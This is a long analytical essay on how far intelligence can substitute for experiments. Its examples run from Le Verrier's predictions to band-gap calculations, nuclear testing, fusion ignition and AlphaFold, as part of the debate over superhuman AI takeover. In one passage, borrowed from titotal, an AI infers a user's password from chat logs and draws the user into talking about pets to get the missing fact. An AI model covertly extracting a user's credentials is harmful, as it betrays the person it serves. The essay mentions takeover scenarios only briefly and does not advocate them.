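### Mercury, Neptune and Vulcan

Mercury's oval orbit slowly turns, so the planet's closest point to the Sun shifts a little each century. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that about 38 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) remained unexplained, and Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. In November 1915, Einstein calculated the extra shift from his new theory of gravity and got 43. The theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit, and he needed no new observations because the evidence had been in print for decades.

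Old data had also exposed a flaw in an earlier draft of the theory. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso applied that draft to Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft.

So a good enough theorist can sometimes get a major discovery out of measurements that everybody already has. But relativity wasn't the only theory that could fit Mercury's orbit. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit could also be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This looks contrived, but it changes only one number in Newton's law, and astronomers needed evidence from the Moon's motion to rule it out.

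Einstein seems to have had few doubts about general relativity. As Yudkowsky tells it in *Einstein’s Arrogance*, a journalist asked what Einstein would do if Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations contradicted the theory. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. Picking one theory out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, so by the time Einstein could single out his equations, he must already have had most of the evidence he needed to believe them.

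Einstein had made a different prediction in 1911, which weakens this defence. He calculated that starlight would bend by 0.83 arcseconds as it grazed the Sun. He started from the sound principle that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, but he hadn't yet realised that mass also curves space, which doubles the bending. In 1914, German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the effect during an eclipse, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned them. If they had succeeded, they would have found about twice the bending that Einstein had predicted.

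Einstein found the missing half by thinking, which is a point in favour of thought, and his finished theory of 1915 gave the modern figure of about 1.75 arcseconds. But he had good reasons for the first number too, and people don't always notice that a theory they hold is incomplete. In May 1919, British expeditions to Brazil and to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, measured about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, both much closer to the new figure than to the old one.

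Yudkowsky and Soares describe an eight-year wait for this test. That figure is right only if the wait began in 1911, with an earlier prediction that the eclipse would have refuted. The test came three and a half years after the theory was finished. Either way, the delay was serial time that intelligence could not shorten, because it cannot make an eclipse happen sooner.

Le Verrier's own career is a warning about confidence. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws gave it, and he calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. He sent the position to the Berlin observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on the first night of looking, in September 1846, less than a degree away. (Le Verrier had the direction right but the orbit wrong. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is 30.)

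When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier reasoned as he had with Uranus and predicted another planet, or a group of small bodies, closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing a planet there, which Le Verrier named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. A missing planet had explained Uranus's orbit, but explaining Mercury's required a change to Newton's law.

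Le Verrier's reasoning was as good when he wrongly predicted the planet Vulcan as when he correctly predicted Neptune. Both times he used the same laws, similar mathematics and careful observations. A superhuman AI in 1859 might have done better by also considering changes to the law of gravity, and would presumably have given Vulcan lower odds. But after Neptune, it was reasonable to expect another hidden planet, and somebody still had to look for Vulcan to find out whether it existed.

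### What observation alone cannot settle

Unlike Le Verrier, who wanted to know what was already in the sky, a drug company usually wants to know what will happen if it changes something. Observational data are often useless for this, no matter how many are collected.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 tissue samples. A gene is active in half of them, half show signs of disease, and the two usually occur together. The gene's activity might cause the disease, or the disease might switch on the gene. In the invented numbers below, both explanations produce exactly the same observations.

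| Samples out of 100 | If the gene causes the disease | If the disease switches on the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Gene active, diseased | 40 | 40 |
| Gene active, healthy | 10 | 10 |
| Gene inactive, diseased | 10 | 10 |
| Gene inactive, healthy | 40 | 40 |
| Diseased, if a drug had kept the gene off in all 100 | 20 | 50 |

A modest experiment with a drug that keeps the gene off would show which explanation is right, because the drug would prevent most of the disease if the gene causes it and do nothing otherwise. A million more samples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proportions would be the same under both explanations. Solomonoff induction wouldn't help either, since the two explanations are equally simple and fit the data equally well.

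Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, called the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three levels of question: what tends to go with what, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. For almost every possible system, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next.

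The theorem applies to a reasoner that has only the observations, and scientists nearly always know something else. In the 1950s, researchers could not order people to smoke, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that if smokers get the disease nine times as often as nonsmokers, a gene that explains the whole difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. Careful reasoning provided much of the evidence that an experiment would have, although the unusually large effect helped. A superhuman AI would probably spot more such opportunities than people do. It could also read about other researchers' interventions, and the theorem doesn't limit what it can learn from those.

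Sometimes a fact about a particular thing isn't in the data. In another essay, titotal imagines an AI trying to work out a user's password from a week of chat logs. It finds a note that the password is the name of the user's first cat. But the user's parents adopted the cat from somebody else, so the name may depend on the tastes of a person they met once, twenty years ago. The AI can try popular cat names, which is better than guessing at random, but thinking more about the logs will hardly improve its chances. The same is true of starting conditions that the laws of physics don't specify, such as the impurities in a particular block of silicon.

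Yudkowsky can accept all this, since he says himself that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. And a missing fact may be easy to obtain. The AI could start a conversation about pets, and a laboratory can test the silicon. Intelligence can't replace the measurement, but it may help the AI notice that only one easy measurement is missing.

Forecasts can be harder to improve by learning more from existing data. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala notes that many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. But he adds that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't mean humans are close to them.

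### What machines have found in old data

On some tasks, people are clearly far from the limit of what can be learned from existing data. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's chimp in a tree comes from an episode in which OpenAI's o3, an April 2025 model that newer systems have since overtaken, had to say where photographs were taken. It correctly located some rocks near Gorak Shep, a settlement close to Mount Everest, and a nearly featureless plain near the border between Texas and New Mexico, but it couldn't work out where a college bedroom was.

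The same spring, Sam Patterson, a master-level player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, played five rounds against o3 and lost, 22,054 points to 23,179. He had planted false coordinates in the image files, but they did not mislead o3.

These results slightly weaken titotal's argument about images, since a picture of rocks contained more information about its location than most people would have expected. But Patterson lost to o3 by only 5%, so a person with enough practice could also see much of what o3 could. And o3 had learned what soil, plants and skies look like in different places from an enormous number of pictures and descriptions that people had to record first, so it wasn't reasoning from first principles. The bedroom probably contained fewer clues of that kind.

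A game about maps also has the advantage that somebody already knows the answer. A claim Anthropic made in September 2026 is closer to real discovery. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how its model Claude searched DNA databases and found something that scientists had apparently missed, with "only high-level direction" from staff. Claude was told to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

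*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours on more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and then chose the 20 most promising. One copy found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

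The search used about 210 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. That is an average of roughly a thousand per enzyme, or a page or two. The task seems to have required persistence more than exceptional intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's estimate that an expert would have needed weeks or months. If so, the system saved a lot of skilled reading but did nothing that a determined biologist couldn't have done.

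It is less clear how much of the find was new. Researchers had already identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system. A team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

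In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a University of Copenhagen biologist named Mestre says that his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared its unpublished findings with Claude while using it for research. He raises the possibility that Claude's result drew on his group's work. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude did not train on users' inputs, and that its biologists have no access to such conversations.

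Outsiders can't check either account using public information. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the episode provides very little evidence of what an AI can extract from raw sequences. If Anthropic is right, the databases contained an overlooked pattern and Claude found it in a day. Even then, it would be unfair to compare 21 hours with the Copenhagen group's four years, because the group may have spent much of that time trying to find out what the system does. Independent researchers could test this better by repeating the search with a model whose training data they can inspect.

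The search relied on DNA that laboratories had already sequenced, and people did the experiments afterwards. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that those experiments showed the repeats give rise to a set of short RNA molecules. This suggests that the molecules may do something similar to the RNAs in CRISPR. Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown. Somebody will probably have to disable parts of the system and see what changes to find out what it does.

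## Simulating instead of testing

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were much too complicated to solve. The critic of Amodei who said that the laws of physics would fit on a postcard made a more hopeful version of the same point. If designing a battery or a drug requires no new law of nature, an AI with enough computing power could calculate the result and skip the experiment.

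As far as anyone knows, the premise is true of ordinary matter. titotal accepts it in the 2023 essay with the password example, but objects that using the laws takes too much computation.

### The cost of a band gap

The essay's main example is the band gap. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In many crystals, a range of forbidden energies separates the highest band that electrons fill from the next one up, and the width of that range is the band gap. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) and diamond's is about 5.5 eV.

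In principle, a physicist can calculate the gap by solving the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave. But electrons repel one another, so the equation has to be solved for all of them at once. titotal takes the smallest unit of table salt, which has 28 electrons, and divides the space around it very coarsely, into ten points along each of three directions, or 1,000 points in total. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Describing two takes a million, one for each combination of points. Describing 28 takes 1,000^28, or 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so a physicist can leave out the duplicates, but that still leaves about 10^62 numbers to store before the calculation starts.

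Physicists therefore use density functional theory, or DFT, which replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point. This takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. DFT would give exact energies if physicists knew the exact form of one small term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid each other. Nobody knows it, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. It is fast, but it typically puts band gaps at about half their true size. A more accurate family of methods, called GW, calculates how the other electrons rearrange around each electron.

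The amount of computation in an LDA calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, while in a standard GW calculation it grows roughly with the fourth power. titotal supposes that a 128-core computer takes a minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons, and ignores every difference between the methods except this difference in scaling.

| Electrons | LDA (cubic) | GW (quartic) |
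|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The figures show that a method can be efficient in theory and still be useless for a large system, but they are for one modest computer and one way of organising the calculation. In 2020, researchers ran a GW calculation on more than 10,000 electrons in minutes, using improved software and all 27,648 graphics processors of Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Ingenuity and capital together can therefore make a calculation practical even when the computation grows as the fourth power of the system's size, though they could not make a figure like 10^84 manageable.

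titotal also asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%, and answers that no practical method can guarantee this at all. That is still the case. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared several methods with measured band gaps. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the most advanced GW variant was wrong by 0.30 eV on average, and the best of the cheaper DFT methods by 0.58 eV. For a gap of 3 eV, an error of 0.30 eV is 10%. The calculations took several million processor hours in all. The advanced variant was practical only for crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and even then it ran out of memory or time on 70 of the 171 candidates.

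Some of its accuracy is also luck. For diamond, it gave 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5, but only because two errors of opposite sign nearly cancelled. A physicist can't count on that happening in a new material.

Still, the calculation was sometimes more reliable than the measurement. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 4.07 eV, while the measurement in their dataset was 4.8 eV. Two older measurements gave about 4.1 and 4.04 eV, and the sample that gave 4.8 eV seems to have had a contaminated surface. For copper sulfide, the measurements were probably more reliable. A simpler GW variant gave no gap, while experiments give 1.1 to 1.2 eV, likely because real samples are disordered and the calculation assumed a perfect crystal.

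Engineers can use calculations that fall far short of 1% accuracy. titotal describes a screening process in which a rough simulation removes perhaps 90% of the candidate materials, a slower one removes most of the rest, and engineers make only the remaining few in the laboratory. We can roughly estimate how much testing this saves from the errors that Großmann and colleagues found. Suppose that untested materials have band gaps spread evenly between 0 and 5 eV, and an engineer needs one within 0.1 eV of 1.5 eV. Picking at random succeeds about once in 25 tests. The errors of the cheaper DFT method have a standard deviation of 0.68 eV. If they follow a bell curve and the engineer corrects for their average, testing only materials with a calculated gap of 1.5 eV succeeds about once in nine tests. With the advanced GW variant, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 eV, it succeeds about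 once in six. For nearly every pick to be right, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.05 eV.

In this example, the calculation that takes little compute avoids 16 of the 25 tests, and the one that takes much more compute avoids only three more. This is good evidence that calculation can reduce the number of experiments, but it also suggests why eliminating them is much harder.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

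A superhuman AI might find much better approximations than GW. titotal replies that there is a mathematical limit to how accurate a calculation can be in a given time, and that nobody should assume the limit is high. This is fair, but it doesn't follow that the limit is low. Some critics of the optimists try to show that it is low using complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

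Many practical problems are *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a power of its size. Calculating the exact exchange-correlation functional is probably even harder. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient general method for doing so would also solve a class of problems thought too hard even for quantum computers.

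These results concern methods that must work in every case, so they don't show whether the cases that matter to an engineer are hard. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, but mathematicians have still done it for a set of 85,900 points. Simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard too, but many natural proteins fold in well under a second, and the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many of them well. Evolution presumably selected against proteins that got stuck while folding. The limit also applies to physical materials. If a material would need longer than the age of the universe to settle into its lowest-energy state, no sample an engineer works with is in that state, so the engineer doesn't need to calculate it.

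A designer can also choose parts that are easy to predict. Engineers make each transistor on a chip switch between two voltages that are far enough apart that small errors don't matter. Chip designers can then work with simple logic instead of calculating the joint quantum state of billions of transistors, which nobody could do. An AI building a machine without testing it would have good reason to choose parts like these.

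Designers can choose systems that are easy to predict, which is a good reply to the claim that complexity theory proves experiments are unavoidable. The reply is weaker when they can't choose the system. A drug, for example, has to work in the human body, which nobody designed to be predictable. Chipmakers also did a great deal of testing before their transistors behaved so simply.

A result from January 2026 shows that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be misleading. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, sulfur and carbon that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its electrons interact in such complicated ways that researchers have often suggested it is too hard for ordinary computers to simulate, and a standard model of it, with 113 electrons, has become a benchmark for quantum computers. Writing out the model's exact state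 would take about 10^35 numbers. An earlier calculation of its energy on ordinary computers was off by an estimated 63 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), while chemists usually want an error of about 1 kcal/mol.

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy to within about 1.25 kcal/mol on ordinary, non-quantum computers. They realised that the difficulty lay in choosing between a great many fairly simple states. So they tried 78,750 starting arrangements with a quick method, kept 840 for a better one, and used the most computationally demanding methods on only a few. The largest set of calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours.

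Insight did replace computation here, but the final figure depends on extrapolating a trend, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolation. Reaching the same accuracy directly with one of their methods would take about four billion core hours. The model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein. At least two arrangements of the electrons have the same energy to within the error, so the calculation can't determine which has the lowest energy. To rule out another family of arrangements, the team relied on an experiment in which other researchers had labelled particular iron atoms.

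### Machine-learned physics since 2023

In 2023, titotal expected machine learning to improve the speed of calculations in this field more than their accuracy, because most models learned to imitate DFT, including its errors. As a possible exception, the essay mentioned that researchers might use machine learning to find a better exchange-correlation term.

Microsoft has since done this, at least for molecules made of lighter, simpler elements. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, present Skala, a small neural network that replaces the handmade approximation inside a DFT calculation. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from slower, more accurate calculations rather than laboratory measurements. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol,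 compared with 3.2 for the best conventional method tested and 7.3 for a widely used faster one. On a graphics processor, the part of the calculation that Skala replaces takes at most about 30% longer than with that faster method, while the more accurate class of conventional methods takes three to six times as long as Skala.

So the trade-off between accuracy and time that titotal described comes partly from the limits of human approximations rather than from a law of nature. But the remaining errors matter. Skala's average error on the main set of reaction barriers is 1.75 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size makes the predicted speed of a reaction wrong by a factor of about 19. Even an error of 1 kcal/mol, which chemists call "chemical accuracy", makes it wrong by a factor of about five. That may not matter to a chemist who only wants to know whether a reaction will happen,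 but it would matter to one who needs two reactions to run at matching speeds.

Luise and colleagues have added only a little training data on transition metals such as iron. They regard strongly interacting electrons as an unsolved problem, partly because the accurate calculations needed for training are so difficult. Their results are also for molecules, so we can't tell from them how well Skala would do on titotal's crystals. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) makes Skala available in a program that can also handle liquids and solids.

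Another approach skips the electrons altogether. An interatomic model is a neural network that takes the positions of the atoms and predicts the energy and forces directly, after training on a large number of DFT results. This is learned prediction, but with simulations in place of measurements. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, published more than 140 million such results from Meta, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, which would be about 750,000 years on a single core. At an assumed price of one cent an hour, that is $66 million. (Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle.)

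Once someone has generated the training data, the trained model gives answers with a small fraction of the computation that DFT needs, and anyone can download it. But it reproduces the errors of the method it imitates, here the conventional one that Skala narrowly beats. It is also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Of the models Levine and colleagues tested, the one that best predicted energies for new chemical formulas made errors almost four times as large on metal compounds taken from real crystals.

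Faster models don't remove serial time, because a simulation also has steps that must run in order. A program that simulates moving atoms advances about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time, and each step starts from the result of the last. Simulating a process that lasts a millisecond therefore takes a trillion steps, which would take about 32 years if each step took a millisecond to calculate. Specialised hardware can calculate each step faster. In 2010, researchers used a purpose-built supercomputer called Anton to simulate a millisecond of a small protein's motion, which took a few months. Other methods avoid simulating every moment, but they generally require some idea of which moments matter.

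### Chaos, and control instead of prediction

Even a perfect and very fast simulation can fail if it starts from slightly wrong measurements. In a *chaotic* system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so two nearly identical situations soon look nothing alike. If the error doubles every T days, the forecast lasts for

T × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error).

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8 degrees. If the first measurement is wrong by one degree, the error can double three times, so the forecast lasts six days. Thermometers twice as accurate add two days, and thermometers a thousand times as accurate add about twenty, for a total of about 26. To forecast the temperature a year ahead, the starting error would have to be around 10^−54 degrees, and no instrument could measure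 that precisely.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features like gusts and clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists therefore think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, however good the instruments become. Even with satellites and far faster computers, useful forecasts have lengthened by only about a day per decade over the past few decades.

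This is the clearest case in which more intelligence would hardly help, but few engineering problems are like it. People often need only an average, which can be predictable even when the details aren't. For example, a simple calculation shows when the water in a kettle will boil, even though nobody can say where the next bubble will rise.

An engineer can also control a system instead of predicting it. NASA's X-29, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that a pilot could not have flown it unaided. Its computers measured its movements and adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. They didn't need to predict the air's motion a minute ahead, because they corrected each disturbance before it could grow. In the temperature example, a controller that could halve the error every two days would hold the error at one degree indefinitely.

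Sensitivity can even be an advantage here, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA used this to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel, by flying it close past the Moon several times.

Control is a strong reply to the argument that chaos limits what a superhuman AI could build. But control requires measuring things as they happen, so it replaces foresight with sensors and motors, which are capital that somebody has to install. It also requires enough time to react. An AI that emails an order for proteins and has a stranger mix them in a beaker can't make corrections along the way. Neither can the designer of a nuclear explosion, which is over in about a millionth of a second.

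### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out just over a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, and has maintained its weapons since then without another nuclear explosion. This is probably the most ambitious attempt to replace a physical experiment with simulation.

The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo shows the risk of relying on calculation. The bomb's designers expected it to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released fifteen million, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. A faster computer would have given them the same wrong answer, because they lacked a fact about lithium that a much smaller laboratory experiment could have supplied.

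By 1992, weapon designers had computer programs that could reproduce many past tests, but they often had to adjust certain numbers to make the results fit. Relying on such adjustments is risky for any weapon other than the one tested. Since then, the weapons laboratories have tried to replace them with better physics. Between 1997 and 2024, the speed of their fastest computer increased more than a millionfold. They also went back to the records of the old tests and required any new version of a program to reproduce those results.

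The laboratories have also done many experiments, though none with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They X-ray mock weapons as conventional explosives crush them, squeeze small amounts of plutonium, and take a few weapons apart every year to look for signs of ageing. To find out how plutonium changes over decades, they mixed in a form that decays faster, so that the metal went through many years of ageing in only a few. In 2006, they estimated that most of the plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. Every year the laboratories' directors have to tell the president whether they need a nuclear test to settle any doubt, and so far they have not asked for one.

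The laboratories judge whether they can rely on a simulation by comparing two quantities. The *margin* is how far a part's predicted performance exceeds the minimum required. The *uncertainty* is how far wrong the prediction could be. If a part must deliver at least 10 units of energy and the simulation predicts 14, give or take 2, the margin is twice the uncertainty and the part should work. If the simulation predicts 11, give or take 2, the part might fail. So a designer can avoid a test by making the simulation more accurate or by designing the part to exceed the minimum by more.

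The uncertainty is hard to estimate, and old tests help with that only if the new weapon resembles the old ones. In 2007, the US government chose between proposals for a replacement warhead from Livermore and Los Alamos, which had two of the best-equipped simulation teams in the world. It picked Livermore's, largely because it was closer to a design that had been exploded in Nevada decades earlier, which made officials more confident that they could approve it without a test. Congress later cancelled the project.

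Optimists can point out that the programme works, since simulation has for more than thirty years replaced an experiment that experts once thought essential. But the programme has cost billions of dollars a year, so it is not an example of doing without capital. Nobody has exploded one of these weapons to check the simulations, so the evidence that they are right comes from the old tests and from experiments on the weapons' parts.

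### Ten years late to ignition

The National Ignition Facility, one of the programme's machines, shows what happened when designers went beyond their old tests. The $3.5 billion building at Livermore focuses 192 laser beams on the inside of a small metal cylinder. This produces X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen about two millimetres across until the hydrogen fuses into helium. *Ignition* here means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

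The laboratory finished the facility in 2009. In its simulations, the capsule ignited and released a megajoule or more, and the laboratory planned to achieve this by the end of September 2012. By then, the best shots had released only a few thousand joules, well under 1% of what was needed. The laboratory achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15.

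The capsule has to shrink to about a thirtieth of its width while staying almost perfectly round, and any bump on its surface grows as it shrinks. Many of the design calculations simplified the capsule's shape because a full three-dimensional simulation took too long. They also underestimated the effects of some features, including the plastic film that held the capsule in place, which was about a thousandth as thick as a hair but still disturbed the implosion. Researchers needed experiments to find out which of these flaws mattered most. They then changed the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, and tried new capsules.

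It is hard to tell how much of the ten years a superhuman AI would have saved. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, had already judged in 2005 that the first attempts were unlikely to succeed, so careful thought was enough to show that the simulations were less reliable than their results suggested. An AI might also have proposed the more stable laser pulse at the start. But to find out how much the film mattered, it would have needed someone to fire the lasers, unless it could run a far more detailed simulation than anyone could at the time.

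The contrast with the warheads suggests when people can trust a simulation without a new test. The warheads are close to designs that have already worked, laboratories can test most of their parts separately, and their margins are large compared with the likely errors. In 2009, no one had made a capsule ignite in a laboratory, the design had little margin, and small errors grew during the implosion. An engineer designing a bridge in ordinary steel is in a position like that of the warhead designers. Someone designing the first machine of its kind is usually in a position like that of the capsule designers, and can move towards the safer position only by testing parts, adding margin or choosing components that other people have already tested. titotal groups most takeover plans that depend on new nanotechnology with the capsule.

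Near the ignition threshold, repeating a success was difficult. In August 2021, a shot released 1.35 megajoules, but when researchers tried to repeat it over the following months, they got at most about half as much, mainly because the capsules had slightly different flaws. For the December 2022 shot, they used a thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy to gain margin. A Livermore team had estimated beforehand that the chance of ignition was more than 70%, using a machine-learning model that combined many simulations with measurements from earlier shots. The shot did achieve ignition, but the prediction was for a small change to a design that had already come close.

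## Predictions learned from past experiments

The model that estimated a better than 70% chance of ignition for the December 2022 fusion shot combined simulation with learned prediction. Learned prediction starts from experimental measurements that someone must first make, instead of from known laws. It therefore helps most where the laws are too laborious to compute, as in much of biology.

The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, the protein-shape predictor that Google DeepMind presented in 2020. Both sides of the dispute about superhuman AI cite it as evidence.

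### What AlphaFold learned, and from what

Researchers tried for decades to calculate how a protein folds from the forces between its atoms, but this took too much computation and their models of the forces weren't accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 doesn't simulate folding at all. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

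1. The program takes the protein's sequence of amino acids and searches databases for related proteins from other organisms. One of the databases covers more than two billion sequences.
2. It lines up the related sequences. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a bulkier one often needs a smaller neighbour. The alignment therefore contains clues about which parts of the chain end up close together. If a laboratory has already measured the shape of a similar protein, the program can use that too.
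3. A neural network turns these clues into an estimate of how far apart each pair of amino acids lies, and keeps revising it until the distances make geometric sense. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Another part of the network gives each atom a position in space, and gives each amino acid a score for how reliable its position is.

The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. DeepMind used the structures released up to the end of April 2018. Over about ten million samples, training adjusted the network to reduce the difference between its predicted shapes and the measured ones. DeepMind then used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences, and trained a new network on a mixture of the more confident predictions and the real measurements. This improved accuracy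 without any new experiments, though the first network had learned to predict shapes from the measurements in the archive.

Physics has only a small role. The designers built some geometry into the network, and a conventional calculation of atomic forces makes small corrections to the structure at the end. Jumper and colleagues found that these corrections don't improve its accuracy.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had recently measured but not yet published. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

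### The cost of the archive

For optimists, AlphaFold shows that computation can solve a famously hard problem. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark about critics who used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers". He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. He has a point, because the critics had reasoned from the difficulty of an exact calculation, while AlphaFold needs about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids. Measuring a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years.

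AlphaFold saves a great deal of laboratory work for anyone who needs a protein structure today. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold then predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, with confident predictions for 58% of their amino acids.

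Sceptics point out that AlphaFold's training data came from physical experiments. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, calls AlphaFold an extraordinary achievement but says that it "was built on decades of experimental protein structure determination". The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, and *RCSB Protein Data Bank* reports that more than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it since. It now has more than 250,000 structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. When it had about 230,000, *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* estimated that replacing its contents would cost more than $23 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure.

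About 140,000 of the structures were available by the April 2018 cut-off, and at that rate they would cost $14 billion to reproduce. Training the network took 128 processor cores about eleven days, which would cost about $34,000 at an assumed rental price of a dollar per core-hour. This leaves out salaries and the designs that didn't work, but even a thousand times that amount would be a small fraction of the cost of the data.

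AlphaFold has eliminated the need for many experiments, and it could do so because people had already done a great many. The cost of those earlier experiments doesn't prevent an AI from predicting a protein's shape, since anyone can download the archive of results for free. The cost of experiments becomes an obstacle when an AI is used to predict something for which nobody has built an archive.

*Contra EY* argues that there is a huge leap from predicting simple structures to designing protein machines without experiments. Some of its evidence is out of date. It says AlphaFold can't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules and metals that attach to them, but AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can handle many of these. A commenter on the essay had warned against assuming that such models were near their limit. The commenter also suggested that an AI could avoid the proteins it finds hard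 to predict and build its design from a larger number of simple, predictable pieces, much as chip designers use transistors. This is a good reply about shape, but a machine also has to move, react and hold together in water, and the archive contains much less information about that.

### Fewer designs for each success

Drug development gives a more direct measure of how many experiments a learned model can save. Many modern drugs are antibodies, immune proteins that stick to one target, such as a protein on a cancer cell. To find a new one, researchers traditionally inject an animal with the target and collect the antibodies it makes, or screen a library that may contain billions of variants. A learned model instead generates a short list of molecules, which a laboratory makes and tests for binding. The *hit rate* is the share of tested designs that bind, and one divided by the hit rate is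 the average number of tests per success.

A few years ago, protein designers still had to test many candidates. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), researchers generated about two million designs of small proteins for each of four targets and tested about 20,000 per target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the success rates of such earlier methods below 1% or even 0.01%, depending on the target.

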